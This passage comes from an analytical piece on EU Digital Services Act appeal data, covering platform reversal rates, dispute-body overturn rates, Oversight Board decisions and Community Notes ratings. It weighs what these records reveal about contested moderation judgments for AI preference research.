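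Some of the moderated content in that 99% is probably fraud or other illegal material that few people would defend, which makes the 99% a poor place to look for contested preferences. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited what eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that when content breaks both the law and their policies, they record only the policy breach. Snapchat and TikTok cite their own terms for every action they start themselves. Only Snapchat regularly used a database field for content that breaks a policy and is also illegal, which it ticked in 28.9% of cases.

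### From 10% at YouTube to 94% at SHEIN

Platforms used to publish their appeal figures in whatever format they liked. The Commission then imposed a common template, and the first reports to use it cover July to December 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports of the very large platforms and found 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome. The platforms had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of those decisions, or 39.1%. The average hides an enormous spread, as these figures from Maynard show:

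| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | not published |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| SHEIN (online fashion retailer) | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |

Google Search received more complaints than any other service and published no outcomes. The overall reversal rate would be 28% if it rejected all of them and 56% if it granted them all. The Commission's 30% figure covers a longer period, and the Commission doesn't explain in its notice how it treated complaints without a published outcome, so the gap between 30% and 39% isn't evidence that reversals became more common.

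The platforms report all of these numbers themselves and sometimes correct them. Snap published its report in February 2026 and replaced it in April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Maynard's dataset dates from May. Maynard counts partial reversals as reversals, but this should barely affect the social media figures. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Pinterest, among their eight platforms, reported any partial reversals, and these made up 0.5% of its outcomes.

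### What could produce the spread

Google owns both YouTube and Google Shopping, so companies' willingness to admit mistakes can't fully explain the spread in reversal rates. The type of product probably matters more. For example, a marketplace might remove a toy because the seller forgot to upload a safety certificate. Once the seller sends it, the marketplace restores the toy and records a reversal, although nobody disagreed about whether toys need certificates. Maynard also finds that the rates vary by business model. Marketplaces have the highest rates, and the large social platforms other than YouTube and Snapchat fall between 30% and 46%.

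Platforms also differ in how users reach the appeal system. SHEIN's *Digital Services Act* page directs users to appeal through customer service, where staff or software may resolve many grievances before anyone records a complaint. SHEIN reports about 156 million monthly users in the EU and TikTok about 178 million, but TikTok counted 30 times as many complaints. Snapchat's users complain even less often than SHEIN's, at a little over one complaint per thousand monthly users, and they lose 88% of the time, so a low complaint rate doesn't show that users appeal only when they are sure to win.

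Automation is another possible explanation for the gap in reversal rates, but the platforms' reported precision figures don't fit it well. A classifier can make thousands of removals that any human reviewer would undo, and TikTok relies heavily on automation. Software both detected and decided 91% of the cases in its statements of reasons, and TikTok reverses nearly half of the decisions that users contest. But in the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, TikTok claims that 97.6% of the items its automated systems flag really broke a rule, while YouTube claims 86.4% for user content, the lowest of the eight platforms. If automated mistakes drove the reversal rates, YouTube should reverse a larger share of appeals than TikTok, yet its share is about a fifth of TikTok's. Either the two companies measure precision differently or something else explains most of the gap.

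One possible explanation for the gap between YouTube's and TikTok's reversal rates is a difference in how leniently they review appeals. Suppose two platforms each receive the same 1,000 appeals, of which 100 concern clear mistakes, 400 concern doubtful posts and 500 concern clear violations. A strict platform restores only the clear mistakes and reports a reversal rate of 10%. A lenient one also restores the doubtful posts and reports 50%. Leniency alone could therefore produce roughly the gap between YouTube and TikTok, even if the posts and the original moderation were the same. An analyst who collected only reversals would also miss the 400 doubtful posts on the strict platform, and those are the posts that matter most here. The published totals don't show how leniently YouTube or TikTok reviews appeals.

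YouTube's low reversal rate may also be partly due to people who file hopeless complaints in bulk. Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms suspend users who often submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts 1,654,304 such suspensions, of which YouTube imposed 1,516,915. If each of YouTube's suspensions followed two rejected complaints in the same six months, excluding those complaints would raise its reversal rate from 9.6% to about 17%. With three each, the rate would be about 27%. Nobody outside YouTube knows how many rejected complaints preceded each suspension. Suspensions can also raise later reversal rates by removing people who usually lose, and they may deter some people with a good case.

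Finally, platforms define appeals and outcomes differently, which can affect the reported rates. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reported that it approved 43% of Tumblr users' appeals in the first half of 2025 and 42% in the second. Both percentages count duplicate appeals, which fell from 1,441 to 865. Without duplicates, however, the reversal rate fell from 52% to 47%. Tumblr also counts an appeal as approved when it changes the original decision without fully reversing it.

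Tumblr separately reports appeals from people who had flagged someone else's post. In the first half of 2025 it received 161 of these, approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid, typically because people had used the form to send a new report. Such figures contain almost no record of someone in Daniel's position, who wants a cartoon taken down. A platform total that combines both kinds of appeal could easily hide the few users who object to someone else's post among the many who want their own restored.

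### What a statement of reasons leaves out

Reversal totals would be more useful if researchers could connect them to individual decisions. The public database of statements of reasons looks like the place to do this, since the eight platforms alone submitted 630 million entries in six months. Each entry should at least show what kind of content the platform restricted and on what grounds.

Even the kind of content is often unclear. The audit by Trujillo and colleagues found that Pinterest filed every statement under the content type "other", almost always with the label "Pin", which can mean an image, a video or something else, so a researcher studying cartoons could not pick out the images. Facebook and Instagram used "other" for more than three quarters of their statements, to refer to accounts.

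The database omits the content, so researchers can't show a removed post to a new panel and ask whether people disagree about it. It also omits the user, partly to protect personal data, so researchers can't tell whether a hundred removals involved a hundred people or one spammer. Nor does it record appeals, so although TikTok reversed 46.2% of contested decisions, researchers can't identify any of those reversals among its 169 million statements.

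In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested the database format against ten questions that a decision record should answer so that a later reader can explain, reconstruct and challenge the decision and know its limits. The format answers four in full and two in part. It has no place for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether someone else could reach the same decision from the record, and how to challenge it. The first omission matters most for studying disagreement, because an obvious scam and a cartoon that two moderators disagreed about produce the same kind of entry.

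Platforms could use the free-text fields to explain what made a case difficult. Brandes examined 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms, and found that the free text in only two touched on any of the four missing questions. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading that number rises to 24. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding, with Brandes checking the results. But hundreds of millions of entries come from a few large platforms that fill in the forms automatically or nearly so, and those entries are probably not much more informative.

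### Two official counts of the same decisions

Platforms describe their moderation to the public twice, once decision by decision in the database and once as totals in their reports. The two should roughly agree. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, which make up the vast majority of moderation:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
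|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

Facebook's report and its database entries include similar numbers of actions, while YouTube's report includes about 176 times as many actions as its database entries. X sends the database only statements about illegal content. It labels nearly all of its 218,000 entries as synthetic media that a person reviewed without automation on the day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

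The mismatches affect the fields researchers would most like to use. Snapchat attributed 1,755,538 actions to notices from ordinary users or organisations in its database entries, but 2,961 in its report. Anyone who used the database to find posts that other people had objected to would get a very different sample depending on which count is right. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated, so researchers can't use the entries to test whether automation explains reversals on those platforms.

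The data also arrive late and with gaps. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days of the half-year and typically filed a statement 17.6 days after the decision. X sent nothing on 52 days and took a median of 30.9 days to file. A researcher who downloads the data soon after an event, such as a change in a hate speech policy, may therefore get an incomplete record.

The audit can't establish which count is more accurate or why they differ. Platforms may interpret the same category differently, count over different dates or make mistakes. The discrepancies are large enough to affect Agarwal and colleagues' lower bound on wrongful removals, the one calculation that works regardless of who appeals. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, which is 2.8% of the actions in its report and 4.2% of those in the database. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* gives another total from the same reporting round, 112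 million pieces of content removed. The reversals equal 6.4% of that total.

None of these percentages is a proper lower bound, because the reversals may include account suspensions, decisions to leave content up, and removals from before July. The 112 million also includes comments for the first time, so comparing it with earlier totals would be misleading. To get a valid figure, TikTok would have to match each reversal to the decision it undid, and it must have that information, since it restored the posts.

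### The text box that Meta has promised

Even with such a match, a log would show only that a user objected. On Facebook and Instagram, the reason was often missing from the start. According to Slaughter and May, Meta responded to the Commission's preliminary finding of October 2025 by insisting that its tools complied with the law. The dispute ended in a settlement, and on 30 November 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta's commitments were now legally binding and that the company had four months to carry them out.

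Meta must give appellants a text box to explain their complaint and let them attach up to three files, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). With the old form, users could not attach a document to prove, for example, that a Facebook page belonged to them, Ströbele Romero reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026). The Commission told her that closing the case did not mean it had found that Meta now follows all the rules on reporting content.

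The missing box affects how to read older records from Meta. Suppose Inês and a man who posted the same slogan and meant it both appealed in 2025 and lost. She would have explained that she was targeting the mayor, while he would have argued that the slogan was true. Their files look alike without these explanations, although hers may reflect a misunderstanding and his a real dispute about the rule. A reviewer who never read Inês's explanation did not reject it, so her failed appeal is weak evidence that anyone at Meta disagreed with her. Some users could apparently add context from 2023 onwards, so Meta's older logs may mix appeals that came with an explanation with others that could not include one. An analyst would need to know which form each user saw.

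The new form will also make later figures less comparable with earlier ones. Reversals may rise in 2027 because reviewers understand more posts, or appeals may fall because writing an explanation takes effort. In either case, the reversal rate could change even if users' views and Meta's rules stay the same.

Ströbele Romero doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough to rescue wrongly suspended accounts, because Meta seems to automate most of its complaint handling as well as its moderation. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of restrictions across Europe this year, wants Meta to say who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. If a second classifier in effect decides most appeals, a reversal shows that two programs gave different scores, and a model trained on such outcomes would be learning from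 other models' outputs. The explanations users enter in the text box would be far more useful as training data, but the public database has no field for them.

### Appeals against AI companies

AI developers moderate their own users, and a few publish the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports how many accounts it bans, how many banned users appeal and how many bans it overturns. The counts below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), a later edition covering the end of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

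| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026 and appeals rose about as much, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or become more lenient on appeal. The reasons for bans may also have shifted. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, alongside repeated violations of the usage policy. A user in Lisbon whom Anthropic wrongly placed in an unsupported country could win her appeal without anyone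 discussing what Claude should be willing to write. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason for the ban.

Unlike most platform figures, these counts show bans, appeals and reversals side by side. Overturned bans came to 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026. If those reversals corrected real mistakes and concerned bans from the same period, at least that share of the bans was wrong. But a preference model requires examples of answers that one person found acceptable and another did not. A ban does not identify such an answer because it is a judgment on an account, possibly after weeks of conversations.

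OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under "suspension", so a count of suspensions includes people who never lost access. Most of them would have had little reason to appeal. OpenAI also counts two actions when it removes content and closes the account responsible. Both practices inflate the denominator of a reversal rate calculated from these figures.

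Reversals at an AI company can also come from software faults. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked why the company was rejecting appeals after a bug had reportedly shut accounts down. Someone confirmed in a reply that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and invited affected users to open a support ticket. Restoring those accounts would add reversals to a log that are not evidence of anyone's preferences.

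The DSA reports of AI companies also leave out many disagreements about what a model should say, because the law was written for services that host or find other people's content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the official templates do not always suit such a service. The Commission has since placed ChatGPT's search function under the stricter duties for very large search engines, as Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* explains, which should bring more detailed reporting about search. But a user who thinks ChatGPT was wrong to refuse to write a joke about a mayor still has no moderation decision to appeal unless OpenAI also restricts the account or the content.

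## Reasoned decisions by outside reviewers

If the network rejects Inês's complaint, she can take it to an out-of-court dispute body, where an outside reviewer can look at her cartoon and decide whether the removal was justified. Eleven such bodies now operate in the EU. They decide thousands of cases a year, a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of complaints that platforms handle themselves. They decide many of these cases without reviewing the content, because the platform never sends it.

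### The question a dispute body answers

The fullest figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre, which an Irish regulator certified, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. A user submits a short form for free. Staff check that the dispute is within the Centre's scope, which excludes copyright, impersonation and claims that content is illegal, then ask the platform for the content. Reviewers decide whether the platform's decision was consistent with its policies, including any exceptions the platform makes with reference to human rights. If they think it wasn't, they "overturn" it, but the platform can ignore them.

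In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The nipples in the photo were blurred, in line with Meta's rules, so the Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March. The Centre didn't have to decide whether people want nudes on Facebook or whether a rule about nipples makes sense. Reviewers of Inês's cartoon would likewise ask whether it fits the exception for condemning hateful language. A win would show that an outsider read the network's rule differently from the network, but it would be weak evidence that people in Lisbon find the cartoon acceptable.

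Outside reviewers may also reach a different result because they have seen more than the platform's moderators. In ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), ten certified bodies argue that they need different information from what a platform gives its own moderators. If a user reports a comment, for example, the bodies want the rest of the thread and the video that started it. Platforms tend to send only the disputed item and cite data protection law. A body that gets the whole thread can overturn a decision that its own reviewers would have made from the comment alone.

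### When the platform sends nothing

If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre may make a *default decision*, a ruling for the user without any review of the merits. (For posts that are still online, reviewers may follow the user's link instead.) Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre overturned 1,714 decisions after review, upheld 1,193 and made 7,378 default decisions. Among the cases that somebody actually reviewed, the overturn rate was

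$$\frac{1{,}714}{1{,}714 + 1{,}193} \approx 59\%$$

Counting the defaults as wins for the user gives a much more dramatic figure:

$$\frac{1{,}714 + 7{,}378}{10{,}285} \approx 88\%$$

The 88% can legitimately be used as an upper bound on the rate the Centre would have found if it had reviewed every file. It assumes that the platform was wrong in every case the Centre did not review. Assuming that the platform was right in all of those cases gives a lower bound of about 17%. The range is wide because verdicts are missing, as with unappealed removals.

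The unseen cases may have been weaker than the reviewed ones. Roughly 5,000 of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The platform sent content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and the Centre overturned 35% of those, compared with 52% of reviewed content removals and 63% of reviewed decisions to leave content up. If the unseen cases of each type had been overturned at the same rate as the reviewed ones, the overall overturn rate would be about 47%. This estimate is rough because platforms may find it easiest to locate the files for cases in which they were plainly right.

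Default decisions are almost useless for studying disagreement. A default decision in Inês's favour would show only that a company failed to send a cartoon to Dublin.

### Hate speech removed and hate speech left up

The Centre hears from people like Daniel as well as people like Inês. In 39% of its eligible disputes, the complainant wanted something taken down. This makes it possible to compare how reviewers treated the platforms' decisions in both directions:

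| Hate speech disputes, after review | Overturned | Upheld | Overturn rate | Reviewers found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | 35 | 42 | 45% | 55% |
| Platform left the content up | 1,006 | 427 | 70% | 70% |

The last column is strange because the reviewers judged posts that the platforms had left up more likely to break the rules than posts that the platforms had removed. Taken at face value, this means that platforms would do better by reversing all their decisions. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. With only 77 removals, the 55% could easily be off by 11 percentage points, but that would raise it only to 66%, still below the 70% for posts left up.

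Selection is a better explanation. Users contest a removal when they think they have a case, so the removals that reach the Centre include unusually many posts that broke no rules. People who report hate speech choose from everything they see online and can report the worst of it. The 45% and the 70% therefore don't show whether platforms remove too much or too little hate speech overall, but they do show that both kinds of mistake occur in large enough numbers for users to find them.

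The pattern differs for other subjects. Reviewers were more permissive than the platforms about restricted goods, such as drugs or weapons, overturning 65 of 100 removals and agreeing with all 19 decisions to leave content up. They overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. A single measure of strictness that pooled these subjects would average over quite different disputes.

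### Organised complainants

Three organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, about half of the total. They were the Slovak digital safety association digiQ, the Polish anti-racist group 'NEVER AGAIN' and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of digiQ's cases, 64% of those from 'NEVER AGAIN' and 67% of the institute's.

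Together these come to 68%, slightly below the 70% for all hate speech left up, so the groups don't seem to have inflated the overturn rate by picking easier cases than other complainants did. They do affect which subjects the record covers. It has many cases involving Slovak posts about Roma, Polish antisemitism and ethnic hatred among Balkan emigrants, because these organisations work on those subjects. Many groups file in bulk to build datasets for campaigning about risks that platforms overlook. A community without such an organisation could suffer just as much abuse and hardly appear in the data.

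Bulk filing can also fill the record with posts that few people would defend. In March 2026 the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about Instagram comments, many comparing Black players to monkeys, posted around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre had reviewed 20 of the disputes by the time of its report and overturned Meta in all of them. Meta had failed to apply a clear rule, so these reversals are not evidence of a serious dispute between Meta and its critics.

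Even under a single company's rules, the overturn rate depends heavily on which posts reach the Centre. Meta's hateful conduct policy covers both Facebook and Instagram, but the Centre overturned 61% of Facebook's decisions to leave up alleged hate speech and 74% of Instagram's.

### From 59% to 74%

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, published in November 2026, reports that the Centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it was able to review. The October 2025 report had produced a headline figure of "over three-quarters", but that figure included cases where the platform had sent no content (Tech Policy Press, 2025), so the proper comparison for the 74% is the 59%.

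Platforms may have become much worse, or the Centre may have received more of the disputes that users tend to win. It began taking disputes about fraud only in December 2025, and by the summer these were its largest category. According to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud and* (2026), the Centre found a violation in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where a platform had left up a suspected scam.

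The size of this effect can be estimated. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) puts the number of reviewed decisions at nearly 5,000. Taking 5,000 and 1,000 as round figures, the Centre overturned 3,700 decisions, of which 860 concerned scams. That leaves

$$\frac{3{,}700 - 860}{5{,}000 - 1{,}000} = 71\%$$

for everything else. In the earlier report, excluding the 45 scam posts that platforms left up hardly changes the 59%. Scams therefore account for about 3 of the 15 percentage points. To explain the whole rise they would have had to number about 2,800, which fits badly with "more than 1,000".

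The rest of the caseload may have shifted too, but this can't easily explain the other 12 points. At the earlier rates, an overall overturn rate of 71% would require a caseload made up almost entirely of reported hate speech and violent content, where the Centre had overturned 70% and 75% of decisions. Suspensions, of which it had overturned 35%, would have to be nearly absent, although the Centre says that Meta had become somewhat better at sending the content for those cases.

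So the overturn rate probably rose within at least some categories. The cause may be worse moderation, more practised complainants, or a change in the reviewers, since the Centre more than doubled its review team in recent months. Both reports also cover October to March, so the rate for the most recent half-year was probably higher than 74%.

### What User Rights counts

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, reports still higher figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* says that in 2025 the platform's original decision was unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and that it failed substantive legal review in 72.1% of the cases that received one. Eder, Russo and their colleagues, who wrote the article, work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software. The European Commission reports a much lower figure, saying that dispute bodies overturned 52%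 of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

| Body and period | Decided against the platform | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute bodies, Jan–Jun 2025 | 52% | closed cases on three platforms |
| Appeals Centre Europe, Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | 59% | 2,907 reviewed cases |
| Same body and period | 88% | 10,285 decisions, including defaults |
| Appeals Centre Europe, Oct 2025–Sep 2026 | 74% | nearly 5,000 reviewed cases |
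| User Rights, 2025 | 84.4% | concluded proceedings |
| User Rights, 2025 | 72.1% | cases with a substantive review |

The gap between User Rights' own two figures reveals roughly how much of its work ends without a review. If $x$ is the share of proceedings that end that way, and all of them go the complainant's way, then

$$x + 0.721\,(1 - x) = 0.844$$

and $x$ is about 44%. Some of these are procedural rulings like the Centre's defaults. User Rights also has "immediate remedies", in which the platform reads the complainant's explanation at the start and gives way before anyone rules. Eder and colleagues put these at 35.8% of completed cases, with more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

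An immediate remedy is as ambiguous as an internal reversal. The best figure for comparing User Rights with the Centre is therefore the 72.1%, though immediate remedies had presumably already removed many easy cases from it. The two bodies also reviewed different posts from different people. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, so its admission rules also shape the sample.

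Platforms' responses to these decisions may be better evidence of disagreement. The content's final status matched User Rights' view in close to 90% of cases at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms. The Centre made about 1,000 decisions for the three campaigning organisations and knows of only a handful that platforms followed. When a company reads a reasoned decision and still rejects it, two informed parties disagree after seeing the same post and the same rule, which is close to the definition of a contested item. But platforms often don't reply, and they may have disagreed on principle or never read the decision. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions with their reasoning, and publishing the companies' replies would be at least as useful.

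### What a filing fee would select

All eleven bodies are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026) that this encourages quantity at the expense of quality. They write from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an initiative of large technology companies, so they represent the side that pays. But they make a good point about the research behind the law.

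That research is a laboratory experiment reported in Fiala and Husovec's *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (2022). One participant played a platform that had been notified of allegedly illegal content and had to decide under a strict time limit whether to remove it. Another played the creator, who could pay to object. In the baseline game, the objection had a 25% chance of getting through, and if it did, the platform could reconsider. Fiala and Husovec compared this with a game that added an outside dispute body, whose decision was binding. As Sullivan and colleagues explain, the creator paid a fee that was "not negligible", and if she won, the platform refunded it and paid the body's costs.

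The outside body increased the number of correct final decisions without reducing the players' total profits. Most of the gain came from creators who contested wrong removals. The platforms' first decisions became more accurate only in relatively simple cases. This matters because creators outside the laboratory rarely object. Fiala and Husovec cite evidence that they contest fewer than 1% of removals in many copyright systems, although a much larger share of the notices are questionable.

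The law that followed differs from the experiment on both important points, since decisions are not binding and the fee became optional and nominal. Competition then removed the fee, because users can choose which body reviews their case and have little reason to choose one that charges. Sullivan and colleagues report that the Appeals Centre announced a €5 fee but never collected it, an Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026. We therefore can't judge from the experiment how well the present system works.

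Nor does it follow that a fee would give better evidence about contested content. Suppose Inês values her cartoon at €2 and filing costs her 50 cents' worth of effort. If filing is free, she files when her chance of winning, $p$, is above 25%. With a €10 fee that she gets back if she wins, she files only if

$$2p - 10(1 - p) > 0.5$$

which requires a chance above 87.5%. The fee keeps out hopeless complaints and also nearly every close one, leaving mostly clear mistakes. A shopkeeper who values a post at €200 would still file with any chance above 5%. A platform that wants to find its obvious errors cheaply should like this arrangement. A researcher looking for posts that divide people should prefer free filing and put up with the junk.

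Every item in the laboratory experiment also had a right answer set by the experimenters, and "accuracy" meant matching that answer. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how people judge a cartoon on which careful people would still differ.

Researchers could use Hungary to measure the effect of a fee outside the laboratory. If the March 2026 change brought in many more weak complaints, the Hungarian body's overturn rate should have fallen. The comparison would be imperfect because users were also just learning that such bodies exist.

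### What the platforms object to, and the replies

Platforms have complained about consistency since the system began. In *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked for a framework to keep decisions consistent and prevent forum shopping, in which complainants choose the body most likely to side with them. A year later, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership warned of inconsistency, abuse and rising costs in a paper backed by Google, Meta, TikTok and other companies. MLex covered the paper in *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025).

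The overturn rates in the table don't confirm this worry, though it is reasonable. Two bodies with identical standards would report different rates if one received football abuse and the other received artistic nudes. A fair test would give both bodies the same few hundred files and count how often they disagreed. It would also produce several judgments of the same post under the same rule, which preference research lacks.

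The dispute bodies reply that platforms withhold the material they need to make sound decisions. In the year to September 2026, the Appeals Centre requested more than 850 items from Google and received two. YouTube had earlier blamed missing privacy safeguards, according to Black Belt News Network (2025). In other cases platforms refuse to take part, arguing that they punished a user's *behaviour* and that the law covers only disputes about content. ODS Network accepts this argument for things like logging in from a blocked device, but not for suspensions after several strikes, since each strike followed from a particular post. It prints sample refusals that name neither the post nor the precise policy, and says its members will decide such cases anyway, because a platform can't cancel a user's right to redress by declining to answer.

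Both sides have an interest in their account, since the bodies earn fees from cases and the platforms pay them. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study it commissioned and published in November 2026, blames neither. It concludes that the system works and is still developing, and that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical links and cooperation in good faith. The problem areas it examines include which decisions are open to review and what information the parties exchange. Until the parties settle those two questions, the published rates will partly reflect which cases the platforms allowed the bodies to see.

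### Few cases and long arguments at the Oversight Board

The Appeals Centre began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, but the Board's record is very different. The Board decides far fewer cases and explains its reasoning at length in the difficult ones, which makes its opinions attractive as precedents for both moderators and AI systems.

Users can apply to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses what to hear, and its charter directs it towards cases that could guide future decisions and policy. The selected cases are therefore useful for finding hard questions, but they don't show how common those questions are.

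The Board has overturned Meta in most of its decisions, but this overstates how often the two disagree. Once the Board picks a case, Meta often reviews its decision and concedes that it was wrong, as it did over the invented Elon Musk thread and the cartoon about Jewish control of the media. The Board still counts the original decision as overturned. If Meta conceded 20 of 50 cases straight away and lost 15 of the 30 it defended, the Board would have overturned 70% of the original decisions, despite agreeing with Meta in half of the disputed cases.

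The split over the Armenian meme shows how much more a reasoned decision can contain than an outcome alone. The majority and the minority had the same image, rule and statement from the user, and neither defended the idea that Armenians deserved to die. They disagreed only about whether the user had made the mockery clear enough for the post to qualify for Facebook's exception for condemning hateful speech. Without the exception, the line about Armenians was a harmful generalisation about an ethnic group, and the post broke the rule.

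That still leaves two possible sources of disagreement. Let $p$ be a member's estimate of the chance that the user meant to condemn the two statements, and suppose the member thinks that leaving up sincere hatred is $c$ times as bad as removing satire. Restoring the post does less expected harm than removing it when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

Suppose two members both put the chance that the meme is satire at 75%. If the first thinks wrongly leaving up hatred is twice as bad as wrongly removing satire, her threshold for restoring the meme is 67%, so she votes to restore it. If the second thinks it is four times as bad, his threshold is 80%, so he votes to remove it. They agree about the image but disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other. Another pair might share a threshold of 80% but disagree about the image, with one putting the chance of satire at 90% and the other at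 60%. Both pairs would cast one vote to restore and one to remove.

Only the first pair differs in the kind of preference that an AI developer would want to learn. The minority's words about unclear intent seem to suggest the second pair, but a judgment of "not clear enough" depends on a member's threshold as well as their reading of the content. The Board could have told the two pairs apart by asking each member to estimate $p$ before discussing what to do.

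The Board generally writes of "a majority" and "a minority" without naming the members or giving the vote, so an analyst may be unable to tell a lone dissent from a near tie. The analyst also can't follow one member from case to case to learn whether she is consistently stricter about hatred or only objected to this meme.

Public comments widen the range of arguments but do not measure public opinion. Anyone can send one when the Board announces a case, and a comment might come from a single annoyed user or an association with thousands of members, so a tally for and against would mean little. Comments are more useful when they supply history or local knowledge that the case file lacks, such as how people in a country use a phrase.

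Neither side of the Board had to settle the user's broader complaint that Facebook's policies were too restrictive. The Board did recommend that Facebook publish its exception for satire, which Facebook had been applying even though it did not appear in the public rules.

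## Ratings of Community Notes as a map of disagreement

Researchers can follow each of more than a million Community Notes raters from one decision to the next, which nobody can do with dissenting members of the Oversight Board. The raters are volunteers who mark each note, a short correction or piece of context for a post, as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X publishes the ratings and the scoring code after a 48-hour delay (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, *Gaming Consensus*, 2026). Each rater has a pseudonym, so researchers can collect all of one person's ratings, which also creates a privacy risk.

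The median note had 37 ratings in the data Andreou and Sirivianos analysed in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A researcher can therefore see who likes a note and who doesn't, which an appeal file seldom shows. Negative ratings are common, with "not helpful" making up 37.2% of the 126.9 million ratings that Selvam and colleagues count up to January 2025, and "helpful" 59.7%.

However, these volunteers rate the note, not the post. Suppose Inês puts her cartoon on X and somebody attaches a note: "This sign is invented. The town never put it up." Inês rates the note unhelpful because anyone can see she is joking. Daniel rates it helpful because some readers will believe the sign is real, but he would prefer X to remove the cartoon. A third person also rates the note helpful but thinks the cartoon should stay. Daniel and the third person give the same rating although they disagree about the post.

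Raters can also tick reasons, such as good sources or neutral language, according to Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo in *Community Notes* (2025). These reasons can separate complaints about sources from complaints about tone, but they still explain only why someone liked or disliked a note. X's data release leaves out the posts, so researchers may have only the notes to show what people were arguing about.

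### How the model separates agreement from taking sides

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers needed a verified phone number, six months of activity and a clean record to join. At first, a note appeared in public if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, so a large group of like-minded volunteers could get notes published that only they liked. In February 2022 the company switched to *bridging*, a scoring method that rewards notes approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

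The scoring model counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

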